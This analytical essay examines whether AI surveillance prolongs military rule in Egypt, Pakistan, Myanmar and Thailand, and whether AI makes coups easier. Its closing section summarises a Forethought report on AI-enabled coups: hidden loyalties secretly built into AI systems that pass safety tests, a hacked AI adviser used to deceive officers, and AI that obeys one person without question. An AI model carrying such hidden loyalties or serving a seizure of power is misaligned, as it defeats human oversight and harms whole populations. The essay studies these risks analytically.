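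Frantz and colleagues' results don't show whether digital repression works as well for military regimes as for party-led ones. Their analysis adjusted for whether a senior officer led the regime, but that only accounts for military regimes being more fragile in general.

Military regimes end in different ways, so surveillance probably helps some rulers more than others. A junta often ends when its own members decide to leave power, and watching civilians affects that decision only indirectly, by preventing mass protests that would make officers reconsider staying. Strongmen are more exposed to uprisings and insurgencies, so Sisi and Min Aung Hlaing probably have more to gain from watching civilians than a junta does. Whether a ruler can also use these tools against his fellow officers is a separate question.

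Arbitrator armies may have the least to gain from AI. Thailand's generals can keep their veto even if they lose an election, and the Pakistani army's hold on power is now partly written into the constitution.

### Reasons to doubt it

Surveillance can identify protesters, but it doesn't fix what made them angry, such as the price of bread. Geddes's 1999 review found strong evidence that regimes of all kinds are more likely to fall during economic downturns. If Sisi's foreign lenders stopped lending, his intelligence services would probably be among the first to know how unpopular he was, but they could do little about the cause.

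Frightened people also hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran used this in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain the revolutions of 1989. Many East Europeans disliked their governments but pretended otherwise, so neither the rulers nor the opposition knew how many would join a protest once it looked safe. East Germany's government fell despite the Stasi's enormous network of informers. Frantz and colleagues think digital monitoring can help rulers gauge the public mood better, as China's government does by leaving some complaints about local corruption online. That works only while people still dare to complain, and a ruler who imprisons people for critical posts can learn very little from their silence.

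One problem with software meant to predict who will cause trouble is what *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, calls "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". As with the threshold in face matching, fewer false alarms mean more missed threats. Better engineering doesn't remove this trade-off, according to the article, because real threats are rare, citizens change their behaviour, and officials manipulate the numbers they are judged by. Jason Anastasopoulos, who co-wrote the article, told the University of Georgia that AI gives authoritarian regimes "new problems to manage".

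This objection applies less to Myanmar's PSMS, which predicts nothing, though corrupt officials weaken it too.

Feldstein, who argued that AI is useful to autocrats, also doubts how well the systems work. In *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), he says that security agencies often don't share data with one another, and calls for "realistic, empirical verification of capabilities". The four Egyptian agencies that separately bought the same spyware fit his description.

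The hardest problem for researchers is that governments buy surveillance when they are in trouble. A simple comparison could make AI look useless or even harmful to a government's survival, because its buyers were already at greater risk. It could just as easily make AI look more effective than it is, because expensive systems are also more common in states with money and a working bureaucracy, which tend to last anyway.

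### The four countries

None of the four provides a clean test, but the order of events rules out some claims.

| Country | When systems arrived | Protest | Territory | Arrests | Rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | National camera committee in 2015; police operations center about 2024 | Rare since late 2013, apart from a short wave in 2019 | Sinai insurgency mostly over | Thousands in 2019; recently many over online videos | Killings in 2013, foreign money, courts, split between Islamist and secular opponents |
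| Pakistan | LIMS equipment from 2014; new firewall by December 2023 | Big opposition march in November 2024 | Militants still active near the Afghan border and in Balochistan | Thousands in May 2023, before the new firewall | Courts, constitutional changes, fighting with India, parties that need the army |
| Myanmar | New firewall in May 2024; roadside PSMS checks from March 2025 | Mass protests had ended by then | About 27 towns regained by July 2026 | 1,657 in 11 weeks of PSMS checks | Chinese pressure, conscription, air power, divided resistance |
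| Thailand | Face scans in the south in 2019–20; Pegasus in 2020–21 | Peaked in 2020–21, then faded | No lasting change; 75 attacks in the south in August 2026 | At least 1,986 people prosecuted for speech or assembly since July 2020 | Royal insult law, courts, the pandemic, palace backing |

In Egypt, the security forces used violence to end mass protest before most of the surveillance technology arrived. They killed hundreds of people in August 2013, and a law that November banned protests without police permission. The technology may have helped stop protests from returning, but it did not prevent small ones in September 2019, after a building contractor released videos accusing Sisi and the army of corruption. The protests apparently surprised the authorities. Rights groups counted more than 4,000 arrests in the following weeks. Police stopped passers-by in central Cairo largely indiscriminately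 and searched their phones by hand.

Frantz and colleagues use Egypt as an example of better targeting. They write that the government arrested at least 33 opposition figures because of phone hacking that began in 2016. But the New York Times report they cite described 33 targets, two of whom had been arrested.

Myanmar has the clearest evidence that a surveillance system leads to arrests, and that arrests alone aren't enough to keep control. ACLED finds that targeted arrests and abductions are most common in Yangon, Mandalay and Ayeyarwady, where the military has tight control. Elsewhere, the military kills indiscriminately. ACLED recorded more than a dozen mass killings by the military in the first half of 2026, in which over 450 civilians died. Direct attacks on civilians in May were at their highest level since February 2024. Gohdes found a similar pattern in Syria, with selective repression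 in some places and indiscriminate killing in others.

ACLED expects that more people would face surveillance and arrest if the military regained more territory. If so, the military starts using PSMS in a town after troops have taken it. PSMS may then make the town easier to hold, for example by helping the military catch people who send money to the resistance. But it doesn't explain how the military took the town, and PSMS alone would not have prevented the loss of Lashio in 2024.

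Pakistan's army had its new firewall in place before the February 2024 election, but Khan's supporters still won the most seats. They might have won more without the blocking. That November, thousands of them marched on Islamabad to demand his release, and the security forces drove them out. The army then strengthened its position through votes in parliament.

In Thailand, the junta lasted only five years, and parties opposed to the generals did very well in the 2023 election despite years of online smears and spyware. The Senate and the Constitutional Court kept the reformists out of power. The 2020–21 protests faded after activists' phones were hacked, but by then prosecutors had charged most of the leaders, and pandemic rules had banned gatherings for months at a time.

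Of the four militaries, Myanmar's has the most thoroughly documented system for arresting its opponents and the weakest hold on its country. This fits the idea that governments adopt such tools out of weakness. The tools may still be useful, since the army might be even weaker without them.

AI systems have probably made it easier for the four armies to arrest known opponents and prevent small protests. There is no good evidence that they have kept any of the armies in power longer. Money, allies, courts and willingness to shoot mostly explain how long the armies have ruled.

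### What would separate cause from coincidence

Four countries are too few to measure AI's effect on how long military regimes survive, even if that effect is large. For example, AI might halve a regime's yearly risk of falling, from 13 per cent to 6.5 per cent. Typically, three of four regimes would then survive five years instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Comparisons within a country would work better. In Myanmar, researchers could pair townships that the military held equally firmly but that got PSMS tablets months apart, and compare how arrests, resistance attacks and donations to the resistance changed in each. If attacks fell in each township only when its own tablets came, conscription and Chinese pressure would be unlikely explanations, since both affected the two townships at the same time. But the military probably sent the first tablets where it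 expected trouble, so the best cases would be townships that got theirs late because of a shipping delay or a broken connection.

Researchers could also study accidental gaps in the control of internet traffic. When Mytel's engineers removed links to the firewall in April 2024, the authorities lost control of that company's traffic but not of its competitors'. If the gap lasted long enough, researchers could check whether Mytel's customers read more banned news or organised more than other people in the same towns. Pakistan's change of suppliers in 2023 may have left a similar gap.

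To learn about survival itself, researchers would need the dates on which systems began working in many countries, including those where the government later fell. Sandvine's withdrawal from several dozen countries could help. Its customers lost their supplier at about the same time, mostly because of American pressure rather than a crisis at home. If governments that couldn't find a replacement faced more protest or fell sooner than those that could, that would be better evidence than anything published so far. Governments that found a replacement quickly may also have been richer, so the comparison would have to allow for that.

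Researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as the end of military rule. Frantz and colleagues' data exclude countries where the state has lost control of most of its territory because of civil war, which might exclude Myanmar today. In Thailand, an election can remove the generals from office without removing their veto.

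## Does AI make coups easier or harder?

Nobody has published evidence that AI has helped carry out or stop a coup in Egypt, Pakistan, Myanmar or Thailand. In principle, software that searched officers' messages could protect ruling generals from their own colleagues, while software that helped a few people control a capital could make it easier for an army to overthrow a civilian government. How much either would help depends on why coups succeed.

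### What officers expect of one another

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied the known coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 for his book *Seizing Power* (2014), and interviewed people in Ghana who had taken part in coups or watched them. In his account, most officers try to join whichever side they expect to win, regardless of whether they like the government, because they don't want to be on the losing side or start a civil war within the army.

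Game theorists describe a coup as a coordination game. Suppose ten commanders have troops near the capital. If each expects the other nine to join a coup, all ten join, and if each expects the others to stay loyal, none does. The troops and their grievances are the same in both cases, so plotters win by changing what the commanders expect.

In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, an American radio interview given after Turkey's failed coup of July 2016, Singh described how plotters try to convince other commanders that they have already won. They seize the main television and radio stations, shut the others, and announce victory. The announcement is usually premature, but it comes true if enough commanders believe it. The Turkish plotters had a newsreader read out an anonymous statement, and they didn't shut down CNN Türk before President Erdoğan appeared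 on it. Singh thinks a general who shows his own face is more convincing, because people assume he wouldn't take the risk unless he expected to succeed.

Pakistan's 1999 coup fits this account well. After state television announced that Nawaz Sharif had dismissed the army chief, Musharraf, soldiers took over the station in Islamabad. An aide to Sharif disarmed them, but more soldiers came and retook the station. Sharif's new army chief, the head of the ISI, had no troops of his own, and the commanders ignored him.

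Expectations don't fully explain whether coups succeed. Coups led by senior generals succeed more often, which a War on the Rocks review of the book *Seizing Power* attributes to the generals' influence and connections. Sutton's (2016) review, also titled *Seizing Power*, points out that generals also command more troops, so their success could simply reflect greater force. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the messages officers received, but mid-level officers loyal to the government still arrested them.

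### Rival forces

Rulers need armed protection, but a force strong enough to protect them can also remove them. Egypt's Republican Guard exists to protect the president, but in 2013 it held Morsi prisoner after Sisi deposed him. Its commander, Mohamed Zaki, later became Sisi's defence minister. In December 2025 members of an elite special forces unit tried to overthrow Benin's elected government, according to Journal of Democracy's *How the United States Is Raising the Risk of African Coups*. *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026) argues that American counter-terrorism strategy is raising the risk of coups across West Africa.

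Many rulers respond by creating a second force to check the first, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. De Bruin's *6+1 Questions* (2021) summarises her study of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, which found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside the army's command. But these forces can also anger the army into new coup attempts, and they make an attempt more likely to become a civil war.

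Her earlier article, *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that rival forces work mainly because some of their soldiers have a reason to fight the plotters. Rulers with rival forces didn't face fewer coup attempts, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. Part of that rise may be because rulers create forces when they are already in danger. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) found that dictators counterbalance more after a failed coup, though the effect is moderate.

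In the 1950s, Thai Prime Minister Phibun Songkhram tried to counterbalance the army with a police force that the CIA had helped to arm. In September 1957 the army commander, Sarit Thanarat, overthrew him, and the police chief went into exile.

De Bruin's results suggest that watching officers is a poor substitute for a rival force, because analysts can't fight off troops. But while rival forces apparently don't reduce the number of coup attempts, surveillance might, by exposing plots early.

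### Watching the officers

The Soviet Union had a system for watching its officers long before AI. Secret police officers inside army units reported to their own headquarters instead of to the unit's commander, and political officers represented the Communist Party. Adam Casey compared dictatorships with foreign backers during the Cold War and found that armies never overthrew the Soviet-backed ones but often overthrew those backed by the United States. He explains in Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* that the Soviet Union helped its allies copy its controls and put the army under the ruling party. The United States tried to build professional armies that stayed out of politics, which often gave a weak dictator a strong rival.

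Intelligence agencies without such a party have a worse record. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, set up several overlapping intelligence agencies and a paramilitary civil guard. The guard held off a coup attempt by paratroopers in November 1960 until loyal troops arrived. Diem then purged more commanders, which further angered the army, and it overthrew him in 1963 with American support. None of the armies in Egypt, Pakistan, Myanmar and Thailand answers to a party like the Soviet one, so copying the informers alone might not produce the same result.

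AI would also save less labour here than it does in watching a whole population. Perhaps 2,000 officers in an army hold posts that would matter in a coup, and an intelligence service can watch 2,000 people by hand. Suppose that five of them are plotting, and that software reading their messages flags 80 per cent of plotters and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag four plotters and about 20 loyal officers:

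correct share = (5 × 0.8) ÷ (5 × 0.8 + 1,995 × 0.01) ≈ 4 ÷ 24 ≈ 17%

Investigating 24 people discreetly is quite feasible. Arresting all of them would stop most of the plot, but it would give the 20 loyal officers among them, and their friends, a grievance. Officers also know more than most people about how their army monitors calls, so careful plotters would meet in person.

Surveillance also gives power to the people who run it. Selth (2026) reports in *Myanmar's intelligence chiefs* that Myanmar's generals have twice purged their own intelligence service for this reason, in 1983 and 2004. By the 1990s the service under General Khin Nyunt had become what people called "a state within the state". In 2004 the junta arrested him and dismantled the organisation. More than 3,000 officers went to prison, lost their jobs or moved to other posts. Both purges led to serious intelligence failures.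 After mass protests led by monks in 2007, the generals rebuilt the service.

Language models might ease this problem by letting a ruler ask questions about the intercepted material himself, instead of relying on an intelligence chief to summarise it. But whoever maintained the system could still remove a conversation before the ruler saw it. The ruler would also need to be confident that the model wasn't leaving anything out.

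### Giving officers something to lose

Rulers can also make coups less attractive. *Institutionalized Defense Cooperation and Regime Security* (2026) studies defence cooperation agreements, which are treaties that cover routine matters such as training, joint exercises and arms purchases but don't promise help in a war. In data on 160 countries from 1980 to 2010, the odds of a coup attempt were less than half as high in countries with at least one agreement as in those with none, after adjusting for factors such as income and past coups. Beyond about eight to ten agreements, signing more made no clear difference.

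The explanation is that such agreements bring the army equipment and training that a government can't easily divert to other uses, and that foreign partners may cut off after a coup. But secure governments may also find it easier to sign agreements. To account for this, the study uses neighbouring countries' agreements to predict a country's own, and gets a similar result. This method works only if the neighbours' agreements don't affect the country's coup risk in some other way, which is hard to guarantee.

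Egypt's experience suggests that officers may not need to worry much about losing foreign support after a coup. The United States froze hundreds of millions of dollars in military aid and held back helicopters and fighter jets after the 2013 coup, but it lifted the freeze in 2015. Subscriptions for drones and surveillance software could also give officers a reason not to overthrow a government, but only if the supplier would cut them off afterward. Some suppliers may not, since Geedge sold Myanmar its firewall when the country was ruled by a government that had taken power in a coup.

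### The fall of Faiz Hameed

Lieutenant General Faiz Hameed ran the ISI from 2019 to 2021, and the army's quarrel with Imran Khan began because Khan wanted to keep him in that post. The army arrested Hameed in August 2024 and announced on 11 December 2025 that a court martial had sentenced him to 14 years in prison. According to Dawn, he is the first former ISI head to receive such a sentence. The court convicted him of engaging in political activity, breaking the official secrets law, misusing his authority and causing people wrongful losses.

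The case began when a property developer, Kanwar Moeez Khan, alleged that Hameed and two other officers had organised a raid on his home and offices in 2017, taken valuables, and forced him to pay 40 million rupees and finance a television channel. The Supreme Court referred Khan to the defence ministry in 2023, and a military inquiry followed. The army is dealing separately with an allegation that Hameed conspired with politicians to stir up unrest. None of Hameed's convictions was for plotting a coup.

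It isn't clear how investigators learned of his political contacts. *Who are the three ex-army officers arrested in Faiz Hameed case?* (Rehman, 2024) cites unnamed sources who said three retired officers had carried messages between Hameed and a political party. An opinion piece in the Indian outlet ThePrint repeats a rumour that the army had gathered evidence of his communications with leaders of Khan's party. The army could have used LIMS to gather it, but it could equally have used informers or seized phones. If Hameed did use couriers, he may have been trying to avoid the kind of interception he once supervised.

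Nothing published about the case shows that AI played a part. The case does show that having run an intelligence service gives a general little protection once he has retired and the army chief has turned against him. Hameed has appealed, according to his lawyer in Dawn's *Appeal filed against ex-spymaster Faiz Hameed’s conviction by military court*. The army chief chooses the officer who presides over the appeal court, and can then confirm, change or overturn the sentence himself.

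Pakistan also punishes civilian officials for what they say about the army. Digital Rights Foundation's *Senior NADRA Official Arrested for Alleged Anti-Army Remarks in WhatsApp Group* reports that the cybercrime agency arrested a female employee of the national identity register over remarks in a staff chat. The report doesn't explain how the agency learned of the remarks. Any member of the group could have passed them on with a screenshot and no other technology.

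### The rise of Ye Win Oo

In Myanmar the intelligence chief has done much better. Ye Win Oo led the troops who arrested Aung San Suu Kyi on the morning of the 2021 coup, and in March 2026 he became commander-in-chief. For *Myanmar's former spymaster Ye Win Oo rises to become military chief* (2026), Reuters asked diplomats, analysts and a defector why he got the post. Six people said the main reason was his closeness and loyalty to Min Aung Hlaing. The two men had known each other since Ye Win Oo was a colonel in Yangon, and their families were close.

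Intelligence work also improved under him, and his unit largely suppressed armed opponents in the major cities, an analyst in contact with military officials told Reuters. United Nations investigators have accused Myanmar's security forces of systematic torture during interrogations, including beatings and electric shocks. None of these accounts attributes his promotion to AI. PSMS may have helped his officers find people in the cities, but its roadside checks began late in his time as intelligence chief.

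Selth writes that since 2021 the military has relied more on informers and on technical sources, which he doesn't describe, to watch its own forces as well as civilians. Reuters reports that Min Aung Hlaing has also occasionally detained senior officers to control potential rivals. Ye Win Oo spent five years collecting information about the officers he now commands, which makes him more useful to Min Aung Hlaing than an ordinary general, but also more dangerous if he decides to stop obeying. The analyst who spoke to Reuters expected him to obey for at least two years.

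### Three takeovers without AI

The armies of Egypt, Thailand and Myanmar carried out their most recent coups with television announcements, arrests and troops.

| | Egypt, July 2013 | Thailand, May 2014 | Myanmar, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A public 48-hour ultimatum | Martial law two days earlier | Claims of election fraud |
| Arrests | Morsi, his aides and other Brotherhood leaders | Politicians at a meeting that the army had called | Suu Kyi, the president and other leading politicians |
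| Control of news | Shut pro-Morsi channels | Made stations carry only army broadcasts | Cut phones and internet, used the army's own channel |
| Support outside the army | Huge crowds, senior clerics, some politicians | The palace and anti-government protesters | Mostly the army's own party |
| Resistance | Sit-ins, until the August killings | Small protests | Mass protests, strikes and civil war |

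In Egypt, Sisi announced the takeover on television with the country's leading Muslim and Christian clerics sitting near him, which showed officers that the coup had support well beyond the army. The authorities cut off at least three pro-Morsi channels, and Al Jazeera said security forces had raided its Egyptian station and detained some staff, according to news clips played by On the Media.

In Thailand, Prayuth declared martial law on 20 May 2014 and said it wasn't a coup. Two days later he invited rival politicians to an army building for talks. When the government's representatives refused to resign, he told them he was taking power, and soldiers drove them away. Over the following weeks, the junta read the names of hundreds of people on television and ordered them to report to the army. Most did, so the army didn't need surveillance cameras to find them.

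In Myanmar, the army seized power a few hours before the new parliament was due to meet. Soldiers held newly elected members of parliament in their official lodgings in Naypyidaw. Vice-President Myint Swe, a retired general who had once run military intelligence, became acting president and handed power to Min Aung Hlaing, which gave the coup thin legal cover. No large army unit opposed the coup, which was very successful by Singh's standard.

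Myanmar's army ran into trouble after the coup, when it had to get civilians to obey it. Doctors, railway workers and bank staff stopped work. By late May 2021 the authorities had suspended more than 125,000 teachers for joining the strikes, according to a teachers' federation. Egypt's and Thailand's armies had civilian allies who were glad to see the government go. Myanmar's army had overthrown a party that had just won a landslide, and better surveillance would have done little to win the army such allies.

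AI probably did not help in any of the three, because most of the surveillance systems in these countries arrived years later. Reuters reported in May 2021 that, in the months before the coup, Myanmar's phone companies had received orders to install interception equipment. The army may have used it to track politicians, but their whereabouts were already well known.

### Where AI would help plotters

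AI would help least with seizing power itself. Plotters can find ministers at home and silence a phone company by sending soldiers to its offices. They don't need machine learning to cut off the internet or block a website either. Myanmar's army cut the internet so widely on the first day of its 2021 coup that the country's banks closed. A firewall would have let it block selected apps while keeping other services running. Thailand's junta seems to have tried something more selective a week after its coup, when many users lost access to Facebook for less than an hour. The junta blamed a technical fault, but Telenor said the telecoms regulator had told its Thai subsidiary to block the site.

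Linked government records would help a junta mostly after the takeover, when it is searching for people who have gone into hiding. It could look up their relatives, cars and phone contacts within minutes, if the registers were complete and the officials who ran them cooperated. An army that already has these systems, as Myanmar's now does, would start its next coup better prepared than it was for the last one.

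Fake recordings might affect the coup itself, because officers act on what they think other officers are doing. A convincing video of a respected general supporting the plotters could persuade others to join. But the government could release fakes too, and once officers expect them, they may stop trusting real broadcasts. That could hurt both a general announcing that he has taken power and a president trying to rally loyal troops by video. In Gabon in 2019, some people suspected that a video of the ailing president was a deepfake. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later and cited his speech as a reason to doubt that he could govern. Later examinations found no clear evidence of fakery, so the mere suspicion of AI may have contributed to the coup attempt.

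AI could eventually matter most in helping a junta run the country with few collaborators. Language models can already draft letters, translate documents and sort applications, so a junta facing a strike by office staff could keep some services going. But the models can't treat patients or drive trains, and many of Myanmar's strikers did physical work. When a ministry loses its staff, it usually also loses the knowledge of where its records are and which ones are wrong.

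### Is a coup still necessary?

Armies can also gain power without taking it by force. In Bangladesh in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the army signalled that it wouldn't repress protests to keep Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in office, and she left. The army then supported an interim government and reasonably free elections, but could still influence who governs.

Pakistan's constitutional changes of 2025 gave the army chief much of what a coup would have, with less risk of sanctions or of a split among the generals. Thailand's army can usually rely on the courts to remove prime ministers it doesn't want. A coup has become more of a last resort for both armies, and AI that made one slightly easier probably wouldn't change that.

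But these legal routes are open mainly to the people at the top. A corps commander who expects Munir to remain chief and control his career until 2030 can't get promoted by amending the constitution. Concentrating power in one officer may therefore make him less likely to stage a coup, while giving others more reason to want him removed. Surveillance would then be more useful for protecting Munir from colleagues than for helping him take power from civilians.

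### Machines in place of soldiers

All of this assumes that plotters need other people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove that need. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI. The report points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to obey, whereas AI systems that did these people's jobs might obey one person without question.

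The report describes three ways AI could raise the risk of a coup. A ruler could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could secretly build a hidden loyalty into systems that pass the army's safety tests, and activate it later. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons far better than their opponents. These dangers can reinforce one another. For example, an official with the best AI could use it to hide loyalties in the systems that everyone else buys.

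According to Forethought, this could work without automating an entire army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. The report also describes a scenario that doesn't require robots, in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and can't be stopped. This is a version of Singh's false broadcast that might be more persuasive, because each officer would receive it privately from a source he trusted.

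Forethought says that AI would need to be far more capable than it was in April 2025 for any of this to happen. Commercial models have improved a great deal since then, particularly at programming and hacking. The AI that these four armies are known to have is much more modest.

| What the argument assumes | What the four armies have in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Robots and drones that can replace soldiers completely | Drones with human pilots or preset routes; no proof that any chooses its own targets |
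| AI that can do most officials' work | Searchable registers and watchlists, which people maintain and use |
| One AI adviser that most officers trust | None documented; Egypt claims AI analysis at the Octagon but gives no details |
| Exclusive access to the most capable AI | None known; foreign companies build the leading models |
| Systems with loyalties that testers can't find | None documented |

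The best argument for taking the report seriously in these countries is that their rulers have unusually strong reasons to want such systems. An armed drone that needs no pilot couldn't defect or refuse to fire on a crowd, as conscripts might. A ruler who wanted a few hundred machines to guard the capital might not wait until they were as good as soldiers. None of these countries has strong courts or a parliament that could insist on safeguards. The gap between the two columns of the table could also close faster than armies usually change, because a government can buy a finished product without knowing how to build one.

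The best reply is that a ruler with such machines would still depend on people, though different ones. Somebody has to charge the drones, load the ammunition, repair the network and install updates. These technicians could become a new palace guard, just as able to turn on the ruler. Forethought expects AI and robots to take over such work eventually, but that assumes automation of factories and repair shops as well as armies, a much larger change than buying autonomous weapons. Until then, a general with ordinary tanks and loyal crews could still cut the power to a drone base.

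Foreign suppliers make personal control even harder. An army that can't build or fully inspect its own systems has to trust a foreign company, and perhaps that company's government. Forethought mentions foreign adversaries as a possible source of hidden loyalties, but for these armies a friendly supplier may be the more likely problem. A supplier that can disable weapons remotely could stop a coup by disabling the plotters' weapons or help one by disabling the ruler's. An army could avoid remote shutdown by running a downloadable model on local computers, but it would still have to find out whether someone had tampered with the model during training.

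Rulers who fear coups also tend to avoid giving anyone a powerful new weapon. Casey describes how Diem diverted American aid and put political allies in top commands because he feared an effective army. A ruler today might be just as reluctant to let one general control a large force of autonomous drones. He could split the drones among several commanders, as Forethought recommends for democracies, but he would again have to worry about what the commanders expected one another to do.
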